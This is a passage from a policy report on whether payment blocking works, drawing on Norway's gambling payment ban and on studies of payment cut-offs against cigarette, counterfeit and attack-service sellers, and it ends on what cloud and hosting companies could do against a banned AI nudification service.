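The largest figure comes from the company Gaming Compliance International, which combined its own monitoring with data from others. Pempus, in *US Offshore Gambling Growth Outpacing Legal Sites, Report Says*, reported the company's estimate that the unregulated market grew 45 percent in a year, against 23 percent for legal online gambling. These figures support the view of the campaign that paid for the estimate, which argues that legalisation expands gambling without shrinking the illegal part. The AGA, whose total comes from the Las Vegas Review-Journal's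 *Casino lobby says illegal operators control one-third of U.S. gambling activity*, wants a national crackdown on its members' illegal competitors.

The AGA's total is only a little over half of the campaign's, even though it also counts machines in physical premises. The AGA's own members disagree with it too. It put the illegal share of sports-betting revenue at 24 percent, but *Completely Made Up Numbers* (Pempus, 2025) reported that the owner of Circa Sportsbook and an executive of Churchill Downs put the offshore share at about three-quarters. The FBI (2025) nevertheless repeated the AGA's estimate of $673.6 billion in annual stakes in a public warning, which may give the number more authority than it deserves.

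Some of the disagreement comes from method. The AGA's sports-betting estimate used a survey of 2,454 adults, and people remember their gambling losses badly. Britain's Gambling Commission decided not to use surveys to estimate the country's illegal market for this reason. The alternative is to track website visits, but IMGL (2024), a publication of gambling lawyers, notes that traffic does not show which bets attract people. Researchers also have to assume how much money each visit represents.

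The trend in illegal betting is also unclear. According to Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows*, the AGA found that the illegal share of sports-betting revenue fell from 36 percent in 2022 to 24 percent, while the amount staked illegally rose by about $20 billion. Legalisation in many states could explain the falling share even if blocking by banks had no effect. By all the estimates, offshore operators still take billions of dollars a year from Americans nearly two decades after the Act, but the estimates don't measure how much more operators would take without it.

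### Norway's account orders

Norway avoids the American problem of defining unlawful gambling. Two companies, Norsk Tipping and the horse-racing operator Norsk Rikstoto, have exclusive rights to the main forms of gambling, so an online casino without Norwegian permission is illegal. When Stortinget, Norway's parliament, considered a payment ban in its 2008–09 session, people could already reach an estimated 2,500 or more gambling sites.

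Norway's 2010 ban on processing gambling payments applies to stakes and winnings, and it binds banks, payment companies and the Norwegian branches of foreign ones. But as the government worded it, the ban on stakes applied to card payments that the category code identified as gambling. The regulator, Lotteritilsynet, could also order banks to refuse payments to and from specific account numbers. A gambling company could avoid the automatic block by using another code, and its payments could then continue until the regulator found its account.

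In 2015 Norway's gambling authority, Lotteritilsynet, sent banks the names of 11 payment companies that it believed were avoiding the gambling code. It admitted that it lacked the information to order a block on particular accounts and encouraged the banks to act themselves. In 2017 it ordered them to block seven accounts, five belonging to payment companies and two to gambling operators. In February 2019 it issued orders affecting operators with Maltese licences, including Betsson and Kindred, as Affiverse's *Norwegian gambling authority moves to clamp down on operators* (2019) reported.

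The results of this first decade look weak. In IAGR's *The Fight Against Illegal Online Gambling*, which seems to date from 2019, Silje Sægrov Amble, an adviser at the regulator, said that around 250,000 people chose unlicensed operators, while Norsk Tipping had about 1.8 million customers. She estimated the unlicensed market at nearly €250 million, compared with about €620 million in licensed revenue. The regulator had used its blocking powers against only seven companies by then. But Amble said that many foreign payment companies had left the Norwegian gambling market after receiving a letter about the ban or a copy of an order.

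Norway tightened the rules from 1 January 2020. The proposal, Lotteritilsynet's *Forskrift om betalingsformidling for pengespill uten tillatelse* (2018), made it clearer that banks have their own duty to stop payments without waiting for an order. It would also let the regulator issue orders by the name of a gambling or payment company as well as by account number. Under a later gambling law, Lotteritilsynet's *Informasjonsbrev om betalingsformidlingsforbudet* (2023) included a list of companies that the regulator believed were carrying illegal gambling payments, and banks that received the letter had to investigate them. The regulator can also fine a company for serious or repeated breaches.

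An order normally begins with a tip, often from a bank. The regulator notifies the banks and the account holder, considers their comments and then issues the order. Before issuing *Vedtak med pålegg om å avvise betalingstransaksjoner i pengespill* (2024), the regulator, Lotteritilsynet, proposed to block two accounts that it linked to Thunes, a payment company. One turned out to be an internal account that DNB, a Norwegian bank, used to settle European transfers, and the regulator removed it from the order after receiving comments. Blocking it could have disrupted ordinary payments.

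The same delay gives a seller time to move. On 6 May 2026 Lotteritilsynet gave notice that it would block two accounts belonging to Quickbyte Global. Lotteritilsynet's *Vedtak med pålegg om å avvise betalingstransaksjoner til og fra pengespill* (2026) records that it had added three more by 28 May after further tips. Another company, Damagi Marketing Solutions, was first blocked in September 2023. Lotteritilsynet's *Vedtak med pålegg om å avvise betalingstransaksjoner* (2026) covers it again because several banks had reported that it was still moving gambling money.

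### What the banks do without an order

Norway orders banks to block gambling payments, but the banks' own detection routines may matter more. Lotteritilsynet (2024) inspected how banks were following its decisions and found that many had such routines, which apparently stopped more payments than the orders did. The inspectors also thought that a significant number of card payments probably went through between the notice and the order, and again before the banks carried it out.

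Performance varies from bank to bank. In a survey described in Lotteritilsynet's *Informasjonsbrev til norske banker* (2024), 80 percent of banks said they had built gambling checks into their anti-money-laundering routines. Only 47 percent refused payments from online gambling without a prior order, and 40 percent refused payments to it. The share of banks that thought the ban had little effect rose from 10 percent in 2020 to 18 percent in 2024. Some of those banks may have thought so because they were looking harder and noticing more evasion.

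A case at Finansklagenemnda, the Norwegian board that hears complaints against financial companies, shows that a bank can act on gambling-related payments that have no gambling code and do not go directly to an account under a Lotteritilsynet order. The bank noticed the size and number of a customer's card payments to sellers it knew had links with gambling, and sent a warning the same day. When the customer kept paying, the bank blocked the account in July 2024.

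In another complaint to Finansklagenemnda, a customer had made many payments in 2023 and 2024 to outside companies, including PayPal, and said the money then went to foreign gambling sites. Small earlier payments to cryptocurrency exchanges may also have been connected to gambling. A list of casino accounts would have caught few of these payments. A bank can identify a heavy gambler from repeated deposits to unusual sellers, but a single €10 payment for a fake nude gives it very little evidence.

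### Did payment blocking reduce offshore gambling in Norway?

Lotteritilsynet believes so. According to SBC News' *Norway regulator says overseas market shrinking year by year*, it considers payment blocking its most effective tool overall, because the block makes deposits harder and has led gambling and payment companies to stop targeting Norway. Its estimates for recent years are these:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
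|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegians gambling with foreign companies | – | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Foreign companies' revenue from Norwegians | about NOK 1.6 billion | NOK 1.1–1.5 billion | about NOK 1.9 billion (new method) |
| Foreign share of games where they compete with the monopoly | 29–35% | 22–28% | 31% |

The middle of the 2024 range is NOK 1.3 billion, or about €110 million. Focus Gaming News' *Is Norway winning its war on unlicensed gambling?* reports this as a fall of 18 percent. Across the range, the fall could be anywhere from about 6 to 31 percent. Lotteritilsynet's *Norske pengespel 2024* (2025) calculates that foreign companies had about 9 percent of the whole Norwegian gambling market that year. That market includes lotteries and other games in which they hardly compete.

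SBC News reported that 6 percent of Norwegians had gambled with a foreign company in the previous year, so the 3.8 percent must refer to a shorter period, perhaps a month. If the regulator asked the same question in 2025, the share of players fell by almost a third.

Reported revenue did not fall with the number of players. SBC News' *Norsk Tipping told to curb enthusiasm of its KongKasino brand* put Norwegians' losses to foreign companies at NOK 1.9 billion in 2025, about NOK 500 million more than in 2024. The regulator, Lotteritilsynet, cautioned that it had changed its method and that the two years are hard to compare. If the figures are comparable, the average remaining player lost about twice as much, which is possible if casual players gave up when deposits became awkward and heavy gamblers found a way round the blocks. Lotteritilsynet also worries that people who reach the loss limits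 at Norsk Tipping will move to illegal sites. Because the method changed, nobody can yet rule out that heavy gamblers lost more under a policy meant to protect them.

Even where offshore gambling did fall, payment blocking was only one of several measures. Foreign gambling companies used to advertise heavily on Norwegian television. The Norwegian government's *Forslag til endringer i kringkastingsloven* explained that the regulator could not enforce the marketing ban against foreign companies or issue orders to Norwegian television distributors. A ban covering foreign channels has since closed this gap, and Lotteritilsynet counts it among its most significant measures. Fewer adverts would mean fewer new players even if banks blocked no payments.

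The effect of website blocking is easier to isolate because of its dates. According to the Norwegian Gambling Authority (Lotteritilsynet), internet providers had to block 57 sites under a decision of 24 March 2025, another 47 from June 2025, and 134 more from February 2026. These blocks came too late to explain the lower revenue of 2024, though letters to nearly 50 companies that autumn led some of them to shut out Norwegians before the blocking began. The blocks could well explain part of the fall in players in 2025.

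Companies' withdrawals are harder to interpret because they partly result from the other measures. A company that left might have lost its payment accounts, feared a website block or decided that Norway was no longer worth the effort. The regulator treats attempts to evade the payment ban as one sign that a site is targeting Norwegians, which can lead to a website block. The two measures therefore reinforce each other and together give a company more reason to leave than either would alone.

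Finally, the number of online casino players at Norsk Tipping, the legal alternative, doubled from 200,000 in 2020 to 400,000 in 2025. Some of them would probably have used foreign sites otherwise, but the regulator fears that others, especially young men, are new to casino games. In *Gambling problems halved in Norway thanks to successful policy*, Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health credited the combination of payment blocks, marketing restrictions and tighter loss limits for a halving of gambling problems since 2019. The ministry also cited an industry estimate that spending outside the monopoly had fallen from €600 million to €200 million, but "spending" could mean stakes or losses, so the estimate cannot be compared with the regulator's revenue figures.

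The regulator's claim that payment blocking works best is therefore plausible but unproven. To test it, the regulator would need to compare how deposits to blocked and unblocked operators changed around the date of each order, and it has never published that comparison. The banks have the information, and a government that required banks to cut off a prohibited AI service could ask them to report equivalent data from the start. Norway's figures also come from a country where people could gamble legally instead. Customers of a banned nudification service would have no lawful substitute, so some of the shift Norway achieved would not be possible.

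### The legal challenges

No challenge to Norway's ban on record with the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which checks that Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein follow the rules of the European single market, has succeeded. The Authority received five complaints soon after the ban took effect. It closed them all in February 2011 because it found that states have wide discretion to protect people from unlicensed gambling and that the ban was proportionate to its aim.

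The 2017 account order led to another challenge. The complainants argued that banks would refuse all payments to the listed companies, including lawful ones, and so shut foreign payment companies out of Norway. The Ministry of Culture rejected their appeal. The Lottery Appeals Board also rejected it in November 2017, finding that the order had a sufficient basis in Norwegian law and respected the single-market rules.

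The same complainants also went to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which accepted that European payment law lets a bank refuse a payment that national law prohibits, even when the recipient company is in another member state (EFTA Surveillance Authority, 2020). It also found the enforcement proportionate. The regulator had asked the companies it named in 2015 for evidence of other business, and they had supplied none. Before the 2017 order, the regulator had urged payment companies to separate unlicensed gambling payments from their other payments, and three of them came off the list after they stopped carrying unlicensed gambling payments.

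These rulings came from administrative bodies, so they carry less weight than a court judgment. But they suggest that the notice period makes a block easier to defend, though it also slows the block down. An order against a payment company that served both a nudification site and thousands of ordinary shops would be much harder to justify unless the company first had a chance to drop the site.

### Elsewhere in Europe

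Few other European countries had copied this approach when Julia Hörnle and colleagues reviewed gambling enforcement for the European Commission in 2018. About 60 percent of European Economic Area countries blocked websites, while about 30 percent blocked payments. According to the study, foreign payment services and digital wallets made payments harder to block. These percentages measure adoption rather than use. France's gambling regulator, for example, could block payments without going to court but had not done so by 2020.

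Since January 2023, Finland's gambling law has required banks to refuse payments to operators on a police list of those that unlawfully market gambling to mainland Finland. As in Norway, the authority decides which operators are illegal, but banks must match each company to its payments, which the American agencies expected to be difficult. The effect will be hard to measure because Finland is also giving up its gambling monopoly. Focus Gaming News' *Norwegian regulator hails drop in participation in unlicensed offshore gambling* reports that a licensed market will open in July 2027, after which some of the foreign companies that Finns use now may hold Finnish licences.

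## Payment cut-offs measured in cigarettes, counterfeit goods and attack services

Norway's regulator has never published a comparison of gambling payments before and after its account orders, but researchers have made such comparisons in other markets. They studied American cigarette websites, sellers of counterfeit software and medicines, and services that knock other people's websites offline for a fee, and recorded what sellers in each market did once card or PayPal payments became hard to collect. For one attack service, a leaked database also showed what customers did.

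No law forced the payment companies to act in any of these cases. State attorneys general negotiated the cigarette agreement, trademark owners complained to Visa about the counterfeits, and PayPal enforced its own terms of service against the attack sites. The studies are therefore good evidence of what happens when payments stop, but much weaker evidence of how thoroughly banks would carry out a legal duty to block payments.

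### Cigarettes

In the early 2000s hundreds of websites sold cigarettes to Americans, often from tribal land or from abroad. About 78 percent advertised their cigarettes as tax-free, and most would sell to children. States had little success pursuing the sellers or collecting the unpaid tax from buyers. On 17 March 2005 the major card companies and PayPal made a voluntary agreement with several attorneys general and the federal tobacco and firearms bureau to stop processing payments for these sites. In October the large private parcel carriers agreed to stop delivering cigarettes to consumers. Buyers could still pay by cheque or money order and receive cigarettes through the US Postal Service.

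Ribisl, Williams and colleagues (2011) measured the effect of these agreements in *Effectiveness of State and Federal Government Agreements*. Each January from 2003 to 2007, they visited English-language cigarette sites, and two people independently recorded the payment and delivery methods each site advertised. They also bought monthly traffic estimates for the 50 sites with the most visitors in January 2005, two months before the card agreement.

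The share of sites advertising card or PayPal payments was 99.6 percent in January 2004 and 99.2 percent in January 2005, then fell to 37.4 percent in January 2006. Over that last year, the share accepting cheques or money orders rose from 36.4 to 78.3 percent, so many sellers stayed in business after losing card payments. Large sites were more likely to keep cards. Of the 50 most popular sites, 61 percent of those still open in January 2006 advertised them.

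Ribisl and colleagues found that traffic to the 50 sites, adjusted for the general growth of internet use, fell 3.5-fold. It had neither risen nor fallen in the year before the card agreement. From March to October 2005, visitors fell by about 16 percent a month, from roughly 36,000 per site to 11,000. After the carriers joined in, traffic kept falling, but by only 2.5 percent a month. Most of the drop came before the carriers joined, so the card agreement is the likelier cause.

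The number of sellers, by contrast, rose at first. The researchers found 664 sites in January 2005 and 762 a year later, ten months after the agreement. About 58 percent of the 2005 sites had closed by then, but roughly 480 newly found sites had taken their place. The total then fell to 497 in January 2007. The agreement may not have caused the closures, because the yearly closure rate had already risen from 31 to 45 percent before it, a slightly larger increase than the one that followed.

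The traffic figures have a related weakness. The researchers followed a fixed list of sites that were busy in one particular month. Almost half of all sites close each year, so the list would have lost visitors anyway as customers moved to newer sites, and nobody measured traffic to the 480 newcomers. The study also had no comparison group, such as cigarette sites serving a country without an agreement. Even so, traffic fell at nearly all of the 50 sites, including those that stayed open, and the fall began when the agreement did. The agreement almost certainly caused some of the fall, but the figures don't distinguish smokers who stopped buying online from those who found another site.

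Visits are also a rough substitute for sales data, which the researchers could not afford. A smoker who leaves because the site won't take cards counts the same as one who buys a carton, so sales may have fallen by more than traffic. The payment figures may also understate the effect, because some sites displayed a card logo but told buyers at the checkout that their card system was broken.

*Price, convenience, the buying experience, and other motivations for purchasing tobacco* (King Jensen, Rebentisch and colleagues, 2022) reports that continued online cigarette sales after 2005 led Congress to pass the PACT Act, which President Obama signed in March 2010. The Act closed the main gaps by barring cigarettes from the post, with minor exceptions, and by requiring online sellers to verify ages and pay the tax due. Sales still continued. King Jensen and colleagues suggest that carriers often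 cannot tell what a parcel contains unless the seller discloses it. Banks have much the same problem when a seller uses a false category code.

The 2009 US ban on flavoured cigarettes, which was aimed directly at sellers, offers a rough comparison. *The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban* describes a study by Jo and colleagues of 200 online sellers from 2009 to 2011. The share of American sellers offering flavoured cigarettes fell from 51 to 29 percent, but 96 percent of foreign sellers kept selling the banned products. About six in ten cigarette sites stopped advertising card payments within ten months of the payment agreement. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a seller loses much less by dropping a payment method than by dropping a product. But they fit the idea that an offshore seller can ignore a foreign law more easily than it can ignore its bank.

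### Counterfeit software and medicines

McCoy and colleagues, whose test purchases traced how card payments reach banned sellers, also measured what happened after complaints to Visa. They tried to buy from 40 seller networks, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling software. Of 676 attempts over two years, 429 succeeded, and 30 banks handled the payments. Brand owners began a campaign of complaints in November 2011, and the researchers obtained the dates and account details for about 170 complaints. The researchers were not entirely independent of the campaign, since KrebsOnSecurity (2012) reported that brand owners based complaints on data from the researchers' purchases.

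The researchers looked at seller accounts that a network had stopped using, and recorded what happened the next time they bought from that network. They knew of complaints against 48 of these accounts and none against the other 185:

| Next purchase from the same network | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at the same bank | 5 (10%) | 67 (36%) |
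| Succeeded at a different bank | 33 (69%) | 84 (45%) |
| Failed | 10 (21%) | 34 (18%) |

After a complaint, networks usually moved to another bank and went on selling. Their failure rate was only three percentage points higher than without a complaint, which could easily be chance. But moving was expensive. McCoy and colleagues estimated that in many cases networks risked losing over $1 million in held-back revenue.

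The comparison is also limited because all 233 accounts had already gone out of use, some for reasons the researchers could not see, such as too many customer disputes or a cautious bank. The table therefore shows how networks coped after losing an account. It doesn't show how much a complaint raised the chance of losing one, although the speed with which accounts went out of use after complaints suggests that the chance was high.

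In November 2011 PharmCash, a medium-sized pharmacy network, had one account at the State Bank of Mauritius and one at TBC Bank in Georgia. Brand owners complained about both, and PharmCash stopped using them within two months, which was slower than usual. It soon opened a new account at each bank. It lost those too after a second round of complaints, and opened two more at the Bank of China and the Agricultural Bank of China.

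### Why software sellers collapsed and pharmacies did not

Software sellers did much worse than pharmacies. After a complaint, the next purchase failed for 6 of 16 software accounts but only 4 of 32 pharmacy accounts. These samples are too small to prove much alone, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Until November 2011, 13 software networks shared four banks. By the end of that month, three of the four had stopped serving them, and the networks were trying one new bank after another while refusing more and more orders. One network, OEMPay, told its advertisers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. On a Russian-language forum, one participant wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade, and a week later that all the software networks had closed.

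The main reason seems to be that one large software company complained about every software network at once, and again whenever a network found a new bank. Any bank that accepted such a seller could expect trouble within weeks, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had little reason to do so.

Nobody pursued the pharmacies as thoroughly as the software sellers. The pharmacies were a larger and more profitable business, and some weakened the complaints by replacing Viagra and Cialis with generic versions sold under their chemical names. This left the brand owner with no trademark to complain about, although some customers would not have recognised the name sildenafil. Pharmacies also guarded more carefully against test buyers. Fourteen pharmacy networks telephoned the researchers at least once to check an order, but no software seller did.

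The complaints may not have been the only cause of the collapse of the software networks, because one of the four banks, Latvijas Krajbanka, got into difficulty in an unrelated Baltic banking crisis the same month. McCoy and colleagues also used only Visa cards, and some of the refusals they recorded may have come from sellers who had recognised them. Their purchases ended in mid-2012, too early to show whether the software networks later returned.

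### Luxury goods and specialist processors

Dependence on a few banks did not make the market for counterfeit luxury goods easy to close. McCoy made more than 300 test purchases of counterfeits for a group of luxury brands. According to Michigan Public's *How Major Chinese Banks Help Sell Knock-Offs* (2016), 97 percent of the purchases led to the Bank of China, the Bank of Communications or the Agricultural Bank of China. The brands complained to Visa, Visa complained to the banks, and the banks closed the accounts. The sellers then reappeared, often with the same web address and the same bank.

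Visa's fines for banks started at $5,000 and rose to $200,000 for repeat offenders, small sums for banks of that size. McCoy thought Visa could not push these banks very hard, because they also handled a great deal of lawful business and gave it access to a huge market. The brands also had trouble getting information. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that Chinese banks, which had sometimes disclosed account records in American lawsuits, were enforcing secrecy rules more strictly.

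The brands' trade coalition told the newspaper that since 2012 it had helped to close over 4,900 accounts that collected payments for 200,000 counterfeit sites. That is about 40 sites per account, which supports the argument that accounts are scarcer than websites. But the coalition counted closures, so a seller who reopened at the same bank would still count as a success.

As the complaints continued, counterfeiters began to hire specialists. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes "rogue payment facilitators", which obtain card processing for sellers who would struggle to get it themselves. In a later study, McCoy and three co-authors used secret shoppers to trace the accounts behind counterfeit sites. McCoy says in an APWG release, *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*, that the facilitators set up shell companies, open bank accounts in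 those companies' names, and try to detect and block test buyers.

McCoy still considers payment the best place to intervene, because an account remains much harder to replace than a website. Co-author Stephen Gaffigan is a lawyer for the luxury brands, so the team had an interest in that conclusion. The argument about cost is convincing, but it does not show how many counterfeiters gave up. A specialist can also spread the cost of a lost account across many sellers, which may make payment processing possible for sellers too small to manage it alone.

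### Attack services

Attack services, often called "booters" or "stressers", let customers overload a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A subscription usually costs $10 to $300 a month. Most targets are home connections and gaming servers, although the operators claim to offer a testing tool for network managers.

The market for attack services is the one in these studies that most resembles the market for a banned AI service such as a nudification site. The sellers are small, the product is digital and cheap, and the customer is satisfied while someone else is harmed. Not all the sellers were offshore, however. An earlier version of Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) included PayPal's figures on where people logged in to the accounts behind these sites. About 44 percent of the operators' accounts were linked to the United States and 15 percent to Pakistan,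 although a few operators with many accounts could have distorted the figures.

In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2016) began with 60 attack sites that accepted PayPal. They wrote software that clicked through to each site's PayPal page, logged in as a customer and read the seller's account identifier without completing the payment. This let them check a site every day for free, which is impossible with card payments. In June 2014, after about six weeks of monitoring, they began reporting the accounts to PayPal. PayPal froze the accounts and any money in them, and searched for more such accounts on its own.

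Karami and colleagues analysed the 23 attack-service sites that could take PayPal at least half the time before the cut-offs and used at least one PayPal account afterwards. The average life of a PayPal account fell from 7.8 days to 3.1 days, a statistically significant drop. The share of time the sites could not take PayPal rose from about 20 percent to 63 percent. Seven of the 23 closed during the study, and most of the others moved to alternatives such as Bitcoin.

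The operators' own posts support the figures. The owners of one closed site blamed PayPal on its front page for shutting them down so often that they had to pay for servers themselves. But two sites avoided long interruptions by constantly replacing their accounts, and one used 22 accounts in under seven weeks. Others hid their web address from PayPal by sending customers through an intermediate site, or asked customers to request payment details from support staff. These methods made the sites harder to monitor, but having to contact support staff also put off customers who wanted instant access.

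This study also has no comparison group, because the researchers reported every site they followed. Attack sites often disappear, so some of the seven might have closed anyway. How the researchers chose the 23 sites could bias the result in the other direction, since a site that gave up PayPal on the day of the first reports would not have qualified. They also measured whether sites could collect payments, which is an indirect measure of how much the sites earned or how many attacks they launched.

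The sites kept returning to PayPal partly because they were too small for ordinary card processing. Karami and colleagues estimated that a dedicated card account for such a risky business cost about $25,000 to $50,000 in upfront capital, fees and possible fines. Asylum Stresser, a site whose records leaked, had earned about $35,000 over 18 months. Illegal pharmacies with millions of dollars in monthly revenue could afford several such accounts. A small AI service without access to PayPal or a similar company would face the same problem as the attack sites, unless a specialist processor accepted it.

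Another service, Lizard Stresser, accepted only Bitcoin, and 42 of its 225 support requests were from people who wanted to pay with PayPal. Fewer than 2 percent of the people who registered became paying customers, compared with 15 and 23 percent at two services that took PayPal. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of the payment method, because Lizard Stresser's founders had become famous for attacks on the Xbox and PlayStation networks, and many people may have registered out of curiosity.

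### What vDOS customers did without PayPal

The best evidence on buyers comes from vDOS, perhaps the most successful attack service of its time. A hacker obtained its database in 2016, shortly before police arrested two men accused of running it. In *Booted*, Brunt, Pandey and McCoy used the records to study two years in which vDOS earned over $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks.

PayPal began to close the accounts of the attack service vDOS in mid-2015. According to research quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2017), vDOS's monthly revenue peaked at over $42,000 just before the closures and was just over $20,000 in the last full month on record. By August 2015, PayPal income had dropped by $12,458, or 44 percent, from its average over the previous five months. Bitcoin income rose by $6,360, or 71 percent, making up about half of the loss. In September, vDOS collected $18,167 in card payments through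 other companies, but most of these arrangements soon ended, probably because the companies found out what it sold. Card income had shrunk to $1,700 by June 2016, and in July vDOS received only Bitcoin.

Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, in *Undermining Cybercrime*, used the same database to follow individual users. They found that people who had paid through regulated companies such as PayPal were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin, and that most left the service instead.

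Yet the revenue figures imply that Bitcoin income roughly doubled over the year, from about $9,000 a month to nearly $20,000. If few former PayPal customers switched, much of the increase must have come from new customers or from existing Bitcoin users spending more. So a seller can lose most of its current customers to a payment cut-off and still recruit new ones who are used to paying another way.

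A commenter on the KrebsOnSecurity article argued that vDOS had ended up better off. The commenter wrote that PayPal had been freezing attack sites' accounts for years and that less than half of the money generally reached the owners, so $20,000 in Bitcoin could be worth more to them than $40,000 through PayPal. The commenter gave no evidence for that fraction. But the database records what customers paid, which may be much more than the owners kept, so the fall in revenue probably overstates the fall in profit.

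The number of attacks, which matters more to victims than the owners' profit, fell about 40 percent, from a recorded peak of just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000. The attack records are incomplete, and the researchers describe the link to the payment closures as a correlation. Some customers may also have moved to a competitor that still accepted PayPal, in which case the total number of attacks on the internet fell by less.

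Attack services later adapted to payment cut-offs. According to an FBI affidavit described by the cybersecurity company Intel 471, customers usually paid in cryptocurrency, although some services still took PayPal or Google Wallet.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Market | Result of the cut-off | How sellers responded | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribisl and colleagues | Cigarettes | Sites advertising cards or PayPal fell from 99.2% to 37.4%; traffic to 50 large sites fell 3.5-fold | Cheques and money orders; 664 sellers became 762, then 497 | No comparison group; fixed list of sites; traffic instead of sales |
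| McCoy and colleagues | Counterfeit software and medicines | After a complaint, the next purchase went through a different bank for 69% of accounts and failed for 21%, against 45% and 18% without one | Software networks closed; pharmacies changed banks, codes and products | Few accounts with complaints; one bank failed for unrelated reasons |
| Michigan Public | Counterfeit luxury goods | Banks closed accounts after complaints | Sellers returned, often at the same bank | Journalistic account with no count of returning sellers |
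| Karami and colleagues | Attack services | PayPal account life fell from 7.8 to 3.1 days; time without PayPal rose from 20% to 63%; 7 of 23 sites closed | Bitcoin, new accounts, hidden web addresses | No comparison group; under seven weeks of follow-up |
| Brunt and colleagues | vDOS | Monthly revenue fell from over $42,000 to about $20,000; attacks fell by about 40% | Other card processors, then Bitcoin only | One service; incomplete attack records |

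### When payment cut-offs worked

The most damaging cut-offs hit sellers who depended on very few payment companies. Thirteen software networks used four banks, and many attack sites took nearly all of their money through PayPal. The luxury counterfeiters depended on only three banks and survived, so it also matters whether anyone can put enough pressure on those banks. Visa's fines and the threat of losing card business probably matter much more to a small bank in Latvia than to the Bank of China. PayPal needed no outside pressure, because the attack sites were breaking its rules. A government planning to cut off a banned AI service would need to know which banks serve it and whether they would lose anything by continuing.

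Most of the buyers were also ordinary people who wanted to pay in a familiar way. Smokers could go to a shop instead, and most of vDOS's PayPal customers did not think an attack was worth learning to use Bitcoin. Buyers of medicines may have been more persistent. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeat orders made up as much as 30 percent of a pharmacy's sales, and some networks survived the complaints by accepting only existing customers. A cut-off should work better against products that people buy on impulse than against those they need or have planned to obtain.

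There is little evidence that the effects last. Karami and colleagues followed the attack sites for under seven weeks after the first reports to PayPal, and the software networks had been closed for less than a year when McCoy and colleagues published. Over longer periods, sellers found alternatives. Cigarette sites used the post until Congress barred them from it, counterfeiters hired specialist processors, and attack services moved to cryptocurrency. Each change hurt the sellers somewhat but also made investigators' work harder.

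The successful campaigns therefore depended on people who kept checking. The software company followed networks from bank to bank, and the researchers' program visited every attack site daily, so it caught even the site that went through 22 accounts. McCoy and colleagues concluded that closing accounts "here and there" raises sellers' costs but rarely makes them quit.

A test purchase costs a few tens of dollars per site, but somebody has to repeat it month after month. The software company paid because counterfeits competed with its own products, and public research grants helped fund the work on attack sites. The victims of a nudification site have no comparable budget and no trademark on which to base a complaint, so a public authority would probably have to make the purchases for as long as the ban lasted.

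## What cloud and hosting companies can see, refuse and be required to do

The companies that supply an AI service's computers and internet connection deal with it directly and can switch it off in minutes, while banks see only its payments. How useful these companies are to a government that has banned the service depends on what they know about their customers and how easily a customer can replace them.

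### Chip renters, web hosts and delivery networks

An AI website usually relies on three kinds of supplier, although one company may fill all three roles:

- A chip renter is a cloud company that lets customers use AI accelerators, the specialised processors that run AI models, and charges them by time.
- A web host keeps the site's pages, user accounts and files on ordinary servers.
- A delivery network, such as Cloudflare, receives each visitor's request first, filters out attacks and passes the rest to the host.

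When someone uploads a photo to a nudification site, the photo might travel through the delivery network to the web host, which sends it to a rented chip for processing. The fake image returns by the same route. Each supplier handles part of this but normally knows little about the result:

| Supplier | What it knows about the customer | What it knows about the activity | What it does not normally examine |
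|---|---|---|---|
| Chip renter | Name, address, card or bank details, where the customer logs in from | Type and number of chips, hours of use, power draw, traffic between machines | The model, the requests and the images |
| Web host | Much the same account details | Storage, traffic, and whatever the public site shows | Private files and databases |
| Delivery network | Often little more than an email address and the site's address | Number and location of visitors, and where the real host is | What the site does with each request |

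The entries for chip renters come largely from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which draws on the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviews with six of them. Cloud companies need most of this information to bill customers, prevent fraud and keep their machines running. They design their systems so that staff cannot normally inspect a customer's code or data. Their contracts allow inspection only with the customer's permission, to keep the system working properly, or when the law requires it.

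A delivery network often knows less about who its customers are, because many sites use the basic service free. But it knows where each site is hosted, which it hides from everyone else. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions the 2018 arrest of someone who ran an attack service. The case began with an investigation into the operator's Cloudflare account, which was linked to a Google account. So even a supplier with few customer records can help investigators find the next supplier.

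Some AI services rent no chips and instead send each request to a model that another company runs. That company can see each request and refuse it, and is much better placed to recognise a banned use than a company that only rents out chips. Heim and colleagues leave these model providers out of their analysis.

### Four roles for a chip renter

Heim and colleagues want governments to give companies that rent out chips four roles in overseeing the most powerful AI models. They compare these companies with airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people, and with banks, which do similar things to prevent money laundering.

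As a securer, a cloud provider would protect its customers' models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it would store information about its customers and their chip use, and hand it over when the law requires. As a verifier, it would check who its customers are and whether their computing matches what they have declared. As an enforcer, it would limit or refuse access to chips.

Records are enough to trace the operator of a banned service after a victim complains, but finding the service before anyone complains requires verification, which costs more and intrudes more on every customer.

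Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as highly feasible, because the cloud company controls the machines. They think the company cannot currently block a particular model wherever it appears without looking at customers' code or data. If the operator of a banned service opened a new account under another name, the company would therefore have no reliable way to recognise the same model.

Their proposal covers only frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, which need enormous amounts of computing. Very few customers can afford that much, so the burden is low. A cloud company could investigate each of them thoroughly and leave everyone else alone. But most small prohibited services would be among the customers left alone.

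### Checking who the customer is

A know-your-customer check means verifying who a customer is before and while serving them. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could do this for customers who rent chips at large scale, if the process is rigorous. For the riskiest customers, they suggest enhanced due diligence, a banking practice that can include commissioning an intelligence report on the people who ultimately own a company.

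They caution that customers can falsify much of the information that cloud companies now collect. In early 2024, websites were already claiming to produce convincing fake identity documents with AI. Customers' privacy rights also differ between countries, and a company that checks identities strictly may lose customers to one abroad that does not.

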